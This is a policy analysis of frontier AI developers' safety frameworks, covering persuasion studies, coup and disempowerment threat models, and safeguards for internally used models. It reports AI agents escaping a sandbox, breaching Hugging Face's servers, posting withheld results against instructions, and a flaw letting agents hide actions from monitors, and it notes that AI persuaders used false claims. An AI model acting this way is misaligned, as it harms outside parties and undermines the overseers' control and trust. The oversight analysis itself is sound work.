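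In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change caused by taking part alone. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all had instructions to persuade by providing information.

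The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

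| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

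The researchers calculated the AI's lead over the coached debaters using only AI results from the same experiment. On that basis, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching appears to have narrowed the gap more than the table suggests. But the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

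The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

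In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

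The experiments leave out much ordinary persuasion. All the participants were adults, so the study can't settle Radsch's concern about children. They had also agreed to take part for pay, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid. Everyone communicated by text with a stranger, so a friend or a doctor might do better than the canvassers. And £1 is a very small amount to give away.

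### What this means for OpenAI's exclusion

The experiments weaken the argument that nobody can measure persuasion before release. Participants received about £12 an hour, so a developer would pay them roughly £2,800 for the time spent in a thousand 14-minute conversations. Even with a control group and a human comparison, such a study would be cheap compared with a long laboratory trial in biology.

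They also strengthen the case that the risk meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which uses 2021 as its baseline. Political campaigns in 2021 could hire canvassers, but not thousands of persuaders who each did better than a champion debater.

The results are further from showing severe harm. A 13-point shift on a policy question doesn't show how many votes would change, which depends heavily on how many voters a chatbot reaches. Suppose one campaign's chatbot talks to 100,000 voters and changes one vote in fifty, or 2,000 votes, while another talks to two million and changes one in two hundred, or 10,000 votes. The first chatbot is more persuasive, so it would be more likely to cross a threshold based only on persuasive ability, even though the second changes five times as many votes.

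The models were also far below OpenAI's old Critical level. More than half of the people who initially opposed a position still didn't support it after the conversation, and the models never tried to get them to make a real sacrifice against their own interests.

The fading supports OpenAI's case, since a harm that mostly disappears within a year looks remediable. But people sometimes make a decision before the effect fades. If a voter changes her mind in the last week of a campaign and changes it back by the summer, her vote still counts and the winner stays in office. For elections and referendums, the size of the effect on voting day matters most.

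One of OpenAI's alternative measures, recording where content came from, looks weaker in light of the study. Such records can help somebody spot a fake photograph, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

On balance, the evidence supports putting persuasion back among the risks that OpenAI measures before each major release. It doesn't yet support a rule that would stop a release because of a model's persuasion score. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is an obvious opportunity to add persuasion back.

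### Seizure of power by a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. A head of state might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company might build secret loyalties into models that an army later uses, or keep the best models' abilities in strategy, hacking and weapons design for themselves.

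The case for including this in a developer's framework is strong because the harm would be severe and very hard to reverse, and because the developer decides who can use its most capable models and which instructions they follow. Few of the other effects in this section depend so directly on what a single company does.

The case against covering coups in safety frameworks is partly that nobody can test whether a model makes a coup possible, because that also depends on the army, the courts and the civil service. A bloodless coup might also fall outside a definition of harm based on deaths and financial losses. And the people who might misuse the model include the executives who run the framework, so the company would have to guard against its own leaders.

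Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less visible way for power to concentrate. If persuasive AI decides political contests, influence goes to the campaigns with the best models. If every campaign has the same models, influence goes to the companies that supply them, because they can choose which positions their models will argue for. Neither outcome requires anyone to break the law or a usage policy. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones.

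Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering this risk. One threshold in version 3.4 applies to AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

For now, Anthropic tests only a narrower part of this, AI research, which it considers easier to assess and able to speed up progress in everything else. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. A model that was excellent at designing weapons but ordinary at AI research would meet neither test. The phrase "global balance of power" also suggests a contest between countries,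 and a president could take over one country without changing that balance much.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with it. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow it unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

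Such records would be most useful to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report afterwards, and the trust can ask for an outside review. These checks offer some protection, but the chief executive, the person they most need to restrain, still makes the main decision.

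Google DeepMind is less worried about insiders, and says that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls are currently enough to handle insider misuse of the dangerous abilities it tracks. That may be true for junior employees, but background checks don't prevent misuse by a company's leaders.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger in which nobody seizes power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if elections continue and every model does as its owner asks. The changes may also reinforce each other, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. The researchers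 argue that people could permanently lose control of society as a result.

The argument for including it is that frameworks are supposed to focus on irreversible harms, and this would be one of the largest. It might also be hard to stop late in the process, when its opponents have lost most of their bargaining power.

But with gradual disempowerment, there is no particular model for a developer to hold back. Each step might be a sensible decision by a hospital, a tax office or a bank, and most steps would do some good. The process is also far from certain to continue to the end, because voters can demand laws that keep people in charge long before they lose the power to do so. A developer that added gradual disempowerment to its framework today would have trouble telling its testers what to do.

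Anthropic has one threshold based on reliance as well as ability. It applies to AI systems that people "highly" rely on, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. The threshold doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because it requires the model to do something harmful, but it shows that a developer can write a threshold that depends on how people use AI.

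### Job loss

The evidence on jobs is better than the evidence on disempowerment, because governments and payroll companies already collect data on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that, since generative AI became common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones.

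Large job losses could reach even OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $200 billion a year. OpenAI would have to decide whether lost wages count as economic damage when employers save the same money and customers may pay lower prices. Unemployment would probably fail the fifth criterion in any case, since governments can pay benefits and people can find other work, although some, such as a 55-year-old translator, may struggle to find it.

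The main objection to a threshold for effects on jobs is that developers are largely selling their models' ability to do useful work. A rule against releasing a model that could replace accountants would come close to banning good accounting models. Remedies such as taxes, benefits and training are also the responsibility of governments.

Yet developers already write tests of this kind for their own staff. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its researchers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind has a threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Both companies set these thresholds because of what faster AI research might lead to, not to protect researchers' jobs. But a developer could ask the same question about accountants or translators and publish the answer a few months before release. This would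 give governments some time to prepare, and no developer would have to withhold anything.

### What a workable threshold would look like

A threshold for these effects probably has to combine what a model can do with how people are using it. It also has to lead to an action somebody can take. Stopping a release is often the wrong action, because it is drastic and the effect doesn't depend on one release.

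Persuasion is the easiest case. A developer could repeat the Oxford experiment with each major model and decide in advance how large a lead over professional canvassers would require action. If a model exceeded that margin, the developer could check the accuracy of what it tells people about politics and limit automated political conversations above a certain volume. It could also make the model's messages in those conversations shorter and slower, since doing so in the experiment removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. Campaigns could switch to a competitor's model to escape the limits, so the measure would work better if several developers adopted it or a law required it.

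Safeguards against seizures of power can take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they have to control who can use it and how. Once a model is capable enough, a developer could require two people from different parts of the company to approve any use without the normal restrictions, and send the records to a body that the chief executive can't dismiss. Outside inspectors or a regulator would have to check that the developer follows these rules, because the company's leaders are among the people the rules are meant to restrain.

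Developers can do much less about jobs and the gradual loss of human influence. The useful signals are national, such as employment among young workers or the share of public decisions that officials leave to AI. A government could decide in advance that a certain fall in employment would trigger extra support for workers. It would need data from developers about what people use their models for, and a framework could at least commit a company to providing that data.

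No company can control the pace of AI development alone, either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges that its proposals to governments have focused on blocking dangerous deployments, and that policymakers may also need to "target the pace of AI development directly". It warns that automated AI research could outpace governance or safety measures.

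That concern covers more of this section's subject than any of Anthropic's capability thresholds, because workers, voters and courts would all find slower change easier to deal with. But Anthropic has committed only to publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on pace or an explanation of why it decided against one. In the same roadmap, it says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", which would leave governments almost no time to act on any proposal.

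## Models used inside the company before release

Much of the AI research that Anthropic expects to automate will happen inside AI companies, using models that nobody else can use yet. Early safety frameworks had few rules for the period before release because most of their requirements took effect at release. That became a practical problem in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into another company's servers. OpenAI has since extended many of its safeguards to training, testing and internal use, but mostly through measures that it could withdraw.

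### Why most duties began at release

Developers had good reasons to focus first on release. Their most detailed threat models were about outsiders, such as a novice who wants help making a pathogen, and outsiders can't use a model until the company releases it. Release also has a public date, so anyone can check whether the company published its test results first, but nobody outside the company can see when staff start using a new model.

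The models were also weak. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that until then it had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. A model too weak to cause severe harm with millions of users was unlikely to cause it with a few thousand employees.

Early frameworks partly addressed the months before release. METR found that published policies commonly include timetables for testing, which can cover tests during training, and commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready.

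### The case against waiting

In 2025, two research organisations argued against leaving most of a company's duties until it releases a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most capable systems internally first, especially to speed up AI research, and that outsiders would have little chance of noticing if something went wrong. METR similarly argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

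According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, researchers who test a model often use a version without the guardrails in the public version. A dishonest employee, or a thief who got into the company's network, may therefore have a more dangerous tool than any customer.

The models themselves are another source of danger, because companies now use them to build their successors. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model that worked against its developers could do harm just by altering a few experimental results or steering researchers away from a useful idea. The researchers would struggle to notice, because they run experiments to find answers they don't already know.

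Testing an unreleased AI model inside a company can harm people outside it, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Transformer that AI is like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't aboard. Most companies test unfinished products privately without hurting anyone else, which Transformer compares to employees driving overpowered trucks around a locked arena.

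By the middle of May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where people share code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The damage was trivial, but the public didn't hear about the incident for at least ten weeks. A duty that begins at release wouldn't have covered the incident.

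Keeping staff away from a model until every safeguard is ready would hinder safety work. Researchers have to use a model to find out how it fails, and some safety tests need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It is more reasonable to ask for safeguards suited to internal work, such as monitoring and limited access, than to demand the same safeguards as for a public release.

### What the current texts require

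The table shows what version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy require for a model that only the company's staff use.

| Model | What the policy requires before any release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse begin with external deployment |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | Security controls, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
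| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical in any category | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic: misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above those already reported | A published analysis within 30 days of that finding, and an entry in the next Risk Report |
| Anthropic: any other internal model | No entry in a Risk Report |

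The rule on self-improvement is the strangest, because a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company, so release makes little difference to the risk. Security controls may stop a thief from copying the model, but they wouldn't stop the model from quietly biasing the research it works on. OpenAI defends the rule by saying that High is only an early milestone, by which it should have made good progress on the safety work it will need at Critical. That is reasonable if the two levels are far apart, but a model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time between them.

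OpenAI's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" is also hard to apply, because version 2 gives no number for it. Scale could mean the number of people using a model or the number of agents running, and these can differ greatly, as when one engineer leaves 1,000 agents running overnight. For a misaligned model, the number of agents and what they can access probably matter more than the number of people.

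Anthropic instead compares each internal model with those it has already reported on publicly. It covers a model in a Risk Report if the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of the earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Because the baseline is the reported models, a series of small, unreported steps can't raise it, but each new report does.

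This test leaves out chemical and biological weapons. Suppose Anthropic trained an internal model far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens but no more autonomous. Anthropic could voluntarily add it to a Risk Report, but the policy wouldn't require this until Anthropic released the model publicly. An internal model has few users, which is a good reason to worry less about misuse, but that doesn't help if somebody steals the model.

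Anthropic's rule also requires the company to publish an analysis, but not to wait for it before using the model. If staff started using a model on 1 June and Anthropic concluded on 20 June that its risks were significantly higher, the analysis would be due by 20 July, after seven weeks of use. Anthropic would have to explain in its next Risk Report how it had decided to use the model and whether that decision still looked reasonable.

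OpenAI's other framework, which it wrote for legal purposes, adds little. OpenAI applies it to internal deployment only "in some cases", and only to risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in cybersecurity, and safety experts accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when strong cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without human direction), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. This account comes from Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*.

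Both readings rely on the same table in version 2. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, where OpenAI describes the risk. A model with both abilities might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

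The critics' reading fits the wording of the rule better, though OpenAI's fits its purpose, since a model that can't act alone is unlikely to escape. Version 2 already includes OpenAI's argument, that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, as one of five kinds of claim that could support the safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore make that argument in a safeguards report, with evidence for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, but under its own reading of the rule, the same argument removes the need for those safeguards.

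Outsiders could not settle the factual question either. Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, so it has no threshold, and nobody can look up how many hours of independent work would be enough. A condition like this can make a clear requirement optional even when the company applies it in good faith.

### The Hugging Face breach

Five months later, OpenAI's models did act on their own for days. The company was testing several of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had set up the agents to work without internet access, but they found a way to communicate with one another and get online, then searched for the answers to the tasks.

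Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

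The main cause was a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, played a smaller part. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the research model and had deactivated and encrypted it. A rule whose duties begin at release would never have applied to such a model.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Most of them already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the test would also check their method, so they carried on for no benefit. Some agents recognised that the attack was on real infrastructure and refused to take part.

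OpenAI missed early warnings. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked the intrusion to its own model the next day.

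OpenAI already had safeguards that could have helped. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI was also monitoring its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the ExploitGym tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

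That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, and a system usually does well on a case its designers have already seen. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Still, even a flawed monitor can catch a problem if OpenAI applies it to the test.

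### Whether the framework covered the test

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, which leaves out Internal Model 1. It also covers agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Internal Model 1 may have met that capability condition, since OpenAI said in July that the model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the clause applies to Internal Model 1 only if running an agent in a test counts as deploying it, and OpenAI doesn't define deployment in the section on which models the framework covers.

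On an ordinary reading, testing a model doesn't count as deploying it. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to test a model before deploying it and to choose safeguards based on the results, so the company can hardly finish the safeguards before testing. The framework even calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

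This explains why OpenAI reduced the models' refusals in July, but not why the monitors were missing, because a monitor can watch an agent without making it less capable. Version 2's section on evaluation calls for testing a model at its full capability but has no rule for containing it, and this gap matters more than the definition of deployment.

The critics have a good case for treating the test as large-scale internal use anyway. The agents worked together for days and took actions on real systems, and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever OpenAI called the exercise. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy", the ability OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. If he is right, the test would have needed misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's February reading of the rule.

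Another clause in Version 2 fits the facts better. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model might pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and bring it under the framework. In its August account, OpenAI doesn't mention having done this. Because the clause depends on the company's own forecast, it gives the least protection against risks the company didn't foresee.

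The matter might be settled if the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, because the duties for a Critical model apply during development, whether or not a test counts as deployment. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the model appeared to meet the criteria, and Johnson agreed. But Johnson pointed out that one version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws used against Hugging Face met that requirement.

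OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. It had promised to take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework after finishing its review. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently hadn't given Internal Model 1 that rating. Without the group's reasoning, readers can't tell whether OpenAI judged the model to be below the Critical threshold or never decided.

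OpenAI learns that a model is Critical partly by testing it at full strength, and that kind of test caused the harm. The framework partly addresses this risk by calling for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. A simpler rule would be to run every advanced cyber test as if the model had already reached Critical, and relax the precautions only if the results were reassuring.

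The breach caused nothing close to the deaths or losses in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That doesn't resolve the question in OpenAI's favour, because the safeguards depend on what a model can do rather than on what it has done so far.

Lawmakers could easily repeat the same omission. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill introduced on 23 July cited the breach as evidence that AI can evade human control, but required reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill had been drafted before the breach became public. Read literally, it would not require a company to report a similar breach.

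### Similar cases elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, the Free Press Journal reported. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents of this kind. The problem therefore extends beyond OpenAI's wording or one badly built sandbox. Companies test models with reduced safeguards to find out what the models can do, and these tests become riskier as the models improve.

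California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The count could include anything from a major intrusion to a model that ignored a minor instruction.

### OpenAI's new boundary

In August, OpenAI began to base its safeguards on what a model can do and what it has access to, not only on whether the public can use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has to monitor all evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For Astra, OpenAI has to monitor any use that involves tools.

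These rules would have covered the ExploitGym tests without anyone having to decide whether a test is a deployment. They leave out less capable models, some of which might do damage when used in large numbers.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, or longer if the monitors were slow to detect the problem. That is much shorter than the days it took in July, but an hour may be enough time for a model that already has the credentials it needs.

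OpenAI also temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each workload before allowing it to resume, and prioritized moving safety and alignment research into more secure environments. Pausing everything would have held back the research OpenAI needed to make its models safer.

The new controls didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite its isolation, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. This shortens only the last part of the delay, because somebody or something still has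 to notice the problem and give the instruction.

On 18 November OpenAI set out the three stages that a model now passes through, with a safety review before it can move from one to the next:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. Because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned, it relies heavily on containment and monitoring, and it keeps frontier training off the live internet.
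- **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for practical work. It can have wider access to the internet and to the company's code and messages, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, built-in restrictions and monitoring.
- **External deployment:** the model becomes available to customers.

This is an improvement on version 2, because a model now has to qualify for internal deployment, and evaluations clearly belong to the research stage. Under the old arrangement, a company could give its whole staff a model months before the main safety decision. OpenAI also says that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

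The reviews may be stricter in practice than OpenAI's description requires. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but doesn't say who makes the final decision in an ordinary case. It describes a review before a model moves to the next stage but not before it enters the first one, where the July breach and the September failure both happened. A useful account of a review would include the model's name, the evidence, and whether anyone recommended keeping the model in the sandbox.

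### The embedded assessors

Outsiders can't buy access to a model and test it unless the company has released it. One way to address this is to use embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access to its systems.

METR and Redwood tried the arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that could not leave the building. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

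On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi has collected the terms and the reactions to them.

| Assessor | Subject of its first assessment | A limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
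| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after a model's initial training | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

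The assessments focus on training and internal use, where outsiders have known least. Apollo's team of six will work for four months and examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot.

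thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but he argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, the company's messaging system, and can speak only to certain people. The engagements are short, too, with just six weeks for the first one by Transluce. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the pledge diluted, and said that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the July breach and know what an assessor would need.

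The limit on Transluce is especially awkward because if Transluce found a serious weakness in OpenAI's tests of a model like Internal Model 1, it would have to keep its results about that model from the public. OpenAI may have trade secrets to protect, but it could let Transluce publish the general finding without describing the model.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether a safeguards report existed and who had approved it. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether its judgements about risk were correct.

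### Anthropic's delay

At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet higher security and safety standards first. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total doesn't show how many were serious.

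Delaying a model's training protects against risks that delaying its release doesn't, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape from a test or be stolen. But it is also easier for outsiders to overestimate how much a training delay slows progress, since Anthropic can keep using and improving its existing models during six weeks without a training run.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work after clearing it for internal use. This is the most direct restriction either company has described on using a new model to build the next one.

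A two-week wait may be too short to learn much. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait could also end before the public learns anything about the model, since Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly higher risks. Outsiders would have more chance to respond if Anthropic published the analysis before the wait ended.

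### Which of these measures are binding

None of these measures is a legal requirement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, and Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary. According to Transformer, existing state laws require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use but set no minimum standard for the safeguards.

OpenAI's August rules and its three stages are even less binding than its framework. The company has announced them as current practice, but version 2 of the framework still contains the old wording. If OpenAI decided next year that monitoring every tool-using test was too expensive, it could stop without amending the framework, and there might be no change log to record the decision. Until the rewritten framework includes these rules, they are evidence of what OpenAI does now but don't commit it to doing the same for its next model.

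The agreements with the assessors are presumably enforceable between the parties, but the public has no right to enforce them, and some terms restrict the assessors more than they restrict OpenAI. OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Altman made his broader promise of employee-level access in a public statement. Anthropic's waiting period is an experiment, and the company can revise the delay.

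Voluntary measures can still be demanding and effective. OpenAI stopped valuable work several times in 2026 when no law required it to, and it says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The weakness is that the company decides when the danger is great enough to act, and outsiders mostly can't examine the models.

Amodei accepts this criticism of his own industry and argues that voluntary commitments are insufficient because a single company's failure could put the public at risk. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and a regulator could block either step. OpenAI would then have had to assess Internal Model 1 before training began in the spring, even though it never planned to release the model.

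## Fine-tuned, distilled and openly released versions

Even a company that assesses a model before anyone uses it has assessed only one version. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a compressed version of a larger model called Muse Spark 1.2. According to *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026), Meta stored each of Muse Glimmer's weights in 4 bits and published them under a licence that lets almost anyone change and sell the result. The 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, compared with 60 at the more usual 16 bits each, so Muse Glimmer can run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta's findings from testing Muse Spark 1.2 might not be true of Muse Glimmer, and Meta can't know what people have since done with their copies.

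A model can change after its assessment in five main ways, and each undermines a different part of the assessment.

| Change | What somebody does | Assumption it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on new examples | The model still refuses what it refused in the tests, and has learned nothing dangerous since |
| Distillation | Trains a second, often smaller, model on the first one's answers | A smaller model is a weaker one, and it inherits the first model's safeguards |
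| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper machines | The compressed model behaves like the original, and few people can afford to run it |
| New tools | Connects the model to a search engine, a laboratory or other software | The tests showed the most that the model could do |
| Release of the weights | Publishes the model for anyone to download | The developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model |

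Releasing the weights matters most, because it allows strangers to make all the other changes without telling the developer.

### OpenAI's rules for derived models

OpenAI applies version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to a significant change in a model's conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the existing report on capabilities or safeguards is then "no longer reasonably applicable". It also applies the framework to "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

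A footnote then exempts most derived models. If OpenAI has determined that a model is below the High threshold, the models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

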